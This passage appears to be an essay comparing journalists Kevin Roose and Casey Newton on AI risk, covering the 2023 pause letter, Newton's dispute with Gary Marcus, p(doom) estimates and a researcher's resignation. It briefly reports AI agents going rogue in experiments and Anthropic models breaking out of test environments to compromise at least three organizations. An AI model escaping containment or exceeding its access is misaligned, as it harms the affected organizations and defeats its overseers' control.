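Roose has since left the Times and become a contributing writer at The Atlantic. Farrar, Straus and Giroux published his history of the race to build superintelligence, *The AGI Chronicles*, on October 6, 2026, and Roose lists it as a Times bestseller. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) highlighted one of the book's themes, that the billionaires behind the technology have been fighting about rogue AI for a decade or more.

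The argument that AI is dangerous is older than chatbots, which makes it less likely that executives invented the danger to sell them. Executives may still be acting out of self-interest, since fear that a rival will be careless is also a good reason to start your own company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

The interviews around the book had a darker tone than the Sydney column. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) took its headline from his remark, "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths." CBS presented this as a comment on AI, though he could have meant the feuding technology executives in his book. If he meant the models, his view had changed considerably since 2023, when he described a chatbot as guessing at appropriate answers. In November, twenty months after complaining in a column that people weren't paying attention, he discussed the year's events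 with David Remnick on The New Yorker Radio Hour. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* listed among them AI agents that went rogue in experiments, a backlash against data centers, and constant public discussion of job loss and even extinction.

### Newton and the pause letter

At the end of March 2023, Newton wrote in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* that he "might have shrugged" if someone had asked him in November 2022 how AI was progressing. He had spent years watching the big platforms hype AI, and few products had lived up to the hype. Then ChatGPT and its rivals came out. By the time he wrote the article, a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat had recently fooled him, and someone had got a leaked Meta language model running on a laptop.

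That week more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed a letter calling on AI labs to pause work on their most advanced systems. Newton went through the objections to it. The linguist Emily Bender called it a "hot mess" and argued that such warnings help AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. Some of the people listed as signatories had never signed. Musk, who had AI ambitions of his own, was the main funder of the institute that organized the letter. Klein had argued the month before that the companies' business models mattered more than their speed, because relying on advertising gives companies a reason to build AI systems that manipulate users.

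Newton thought these were good criticisms but supported the pause anyway. He wrote that he didn't know "if AI will ultimately wreak the havoc" that alarmists predicted, but he believed harm was more likely if the industry kept going at full speed. He had learned this from covering social media, where lies spread faster than anyone can moderate them. This argument doesn't depend on a high p(doom), because even a modest gain in safety justifies a pause if it has few drawbacks.

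Newton's argument was weakest where he called the pause "a minor request in the grand scheme of things." It may have been minor for society, but it required companies in a race to give up a lead, and the labs did not pause. On the next morning's *Hard Fork*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed how he balanced AI's risks against competitive pressure.

Newton also wrote about a proposal from Aviv Ovadya, who had helped test GPT-4 for weaknesses before its release. Ovadya wanted developers to also bring in experts on schools, journalism or the military, who could prepare their institutions for a model before it came out. Newton thought this could be only part of the regulation AI needed. He asked whether the government should create a new agency, and by the end of 2024 he had decided that it should.

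### The quarrel with Gary Marcus

In December 2024 Newton published an essay that called AI skepticism a set of "phony comforts." "It's fun to say that artificial intelligence is fake and sucks," he wrote, but evidence was mounting that it was "real and dangerous." He was criticizing the reasoning that because large language models have serious flaws, superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and the models will fade as crypto collectibles did. He argued that this reasoning gives false comfort because people who are waiting for a fad to pass will not prepare for something dangerous.

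Newton wrote that he had "come to associate" this view with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly," but complained that Marcus's arguments gave academic credentials and an air of rigor to people who do say it. Still, he agreed with much of what Marcus had just told The Wall Street Journal, including that AI needs its own regulator.

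Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, replied that he did not hold this view. He had always said AGI would come, just not soon, and had told Newton so by email before the essay appeared. He expected language models to remain in use as one tool among several in hybrid systems. He also objected to being treated as the representative of a whole field, and named more than a dozen other critics Newton had left out, including Bender and Brian Merchant.

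Marcus's best argument was that people don't have to choose between calling AI fake and calling it dangerous, because a system's unreliability can itself do harm. His examples were propaganda, deepfakes and someone using a model prone to inventing facts to pick military targets. He thought AI was overrated and also wanted strict rules for it right away. He wrote that he would bet heavily on diminishing returns from language models, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it." In his view, even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong was reason enough to start preparing at once, partly because a global treaty might take a decade.

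Marcus was right about the caricature. Newton's concession shows that Newton knew Marcus did not hold the crude view, and it is unfair to hold a writer responsible for how careless readers use his work. But Newton's forecast was better. Marcus suspected that progress had already begun to slow, and wrote that no one had come close to robustly solving mathematical reasoning. AI systems settled open problems in mathematics during much of 2026. Marcus could reply that these systems do more than predict text and so count as the hybrids he recommended, but the slowdown he expected still did not happen.

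The essay focused its criticism on a man who agreed with its practical conclusion. Both men wanted a regulator and preparation for AGI, and both accepted that nobody could guarantee an honest or harmless model.

### Flawed messengers

In August 2026 Newton appeared on the political podcast Pod Save America. Crooked Media's *AI Apocalypse... Now?* (2026) describes the episode as a discussion of whether AI would destroy the world or turn out to be a bubble. He and the host also discussed how far the United States had fallen behind on guardrails and why Silicon Valley misreads what Americans want from AI.

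On September 7 he devoted a column to a series of blog posts in which OpenAI expressed worry. He granted that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame, or seeking rules that suit them, but he argued that the public should still take the warnings seriously.

Moments before he sent it out, a young researcher named Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." His post drew 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

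Three days later Newton admitted that Coxon's post had at first made little impression on him because, in the bubble he lives in, he had heard it all before. Hubinger had been saying similar things publicly since at least 2022.

Newton could have made more of that consistency, which supports his case. Hubinger gave the same warning when Anthropic was small and had no chatbot to sell as when it was worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares. Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning. Neither fits the marketing theory well. Newton also pointed to events that no company would stage for publicity, including cases in which Anthropic models broke out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations. These incidents show that the labs can lose control of a model, which makes the larger warnings more credible, but they don't establish whether the chance of extinction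 is 1 percent or 10.

Newton was more open to strong measures in the column than in his earlier work. He described a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development. He wrote that Sanders had "accurately" said that companies were losing control of their technology, "with potentially cataclysmic results," but did not endorse the bill. His views have shifted since 2023, when he called people who predicted havoc alarmists, but he had wanted the industry to slow down all along.

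### Where the two differ

The p(doom) figures attributed to the two hosts are close. PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*, a list of well-known people's estimates, puts Newton at 5 percent and cites a Fast Company article. Best of AI's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023) dates that article to December 7, 2023, one day after Roose published his own column on p(doom). Later versions of the list add an undated estimate of 5 to 15 percent for Roose.

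The lists don't give either man's wording, which matters because a p(doom) can mean either the overall risk or the risk if someone builds AGI. Suppose Newton thought the odds of AGI were even and that only AGI could cause the catastrophe. If his 5 percent was the overall risk, the risk if AGI is built would be 10 percent. If his 5 percent already assumed AGI, the overall risk would be 2.5 percent. That gap could account for most of the apparent difference between the hosts. Newton's figure also predates the escapes and resignations of 2026.

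Still, 5 percent is half the low end of Dario Amodei's range for the collapse of civilization. By these numbers, Newton was less worried than Amodei, whose company he was covering, and Roose's range only partly overlapped with Amodei's.

Their views on timing are just as hard to tell apart. In his essay, Newton attacked people who were sure superintelligence was far off, and three months later Roose told readers they were underestimating AI. Both wanted people to prepare early, which makes sense even if AGI arrives ten years later than the labs expect.

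Newton has been more open than Roose about the risk of trusting the wrong people. In his farewell to the show, he wrote that he remains "haunted" by the thought that if *Hard Fork* had started a little earlier, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX, would have come on and "beguiled us." He added that he and Roose were both steeped in Silicon Valley's founder culture, which he had found contagious. He was joking about starting a company, but the remark also describes a risk for reporters who work among founders. Roose's reporting has depended on close contact with his subjects, including two hours with a chatbot and several weeks with Anthropic's staff.

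Newton has also made more specific proposals than Roose. In his columns, Newton argued for a pause and then for a regulator, while Roose mainly asked people to notice what was happening in his best-known pieces. This is partly because Newton writes a newsletter that covers regulation several times a week, so he has more occasions to recommend it.

Roose and Newton argued over particular answers and stories, but neither defined his views in opposition to the other's. Newton's sharpest dispute over AI was with Marcus. Newton now calls Roose his co-founder and "something closer to a brother." Their closeness made for a relaxed show, but it also meant that usually only skeptical guests disputed the hosts' shared assumption that very powerful AI was probably coming.

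### AI realism

In the statement launching *Machine Gods* in October 2026, Roose and Newton called their approach AI realism, which means taking AI seriously without assuming that everyone is doomed. They said they had always resisted being doomer journalists.

The record supports Roose's and Newton's claims that they are not doomers, if a doomer is someone who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Estimates of 5 or even 15 percent leave survival far more likely than not. Roose used "doomerism" for other people's beliefs, and Newton placed Yudkowsky at one extreme of the debate. But Newton believed there was a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe while companies were selling AI to hundreds of millions of people. That is an alarming thing to believe about a consumer product, and many of his readers would have called it doomerism in 2023.

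The name "AI realists" places the hosts between cheerleaders and doomsayers, much as Newton's essay had divided people into those who think AI is fake and those who think it is dangerous. Marcus and Read also take AI seriously without assuming that everyone is doomed, so both critics are AI realists by the hosts' definition. Marcus would recognize the weakness in that definition, which omits what really separates the two critics from Roose and Newton: their views on how powerful the technology would become and how soon.

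The middle ground has also moved, so a journalist whose opinions stayed the same would have sounded alarmist in 2023 and moderate by 2026. In March 2023, Newton's support for a short pause put him among those worried about AI. By September 2026, two members of Congress wanted to ban superintelligence, and Anthropic's head of alignment science was saying publicly that AI might well kill everyone within ten years.
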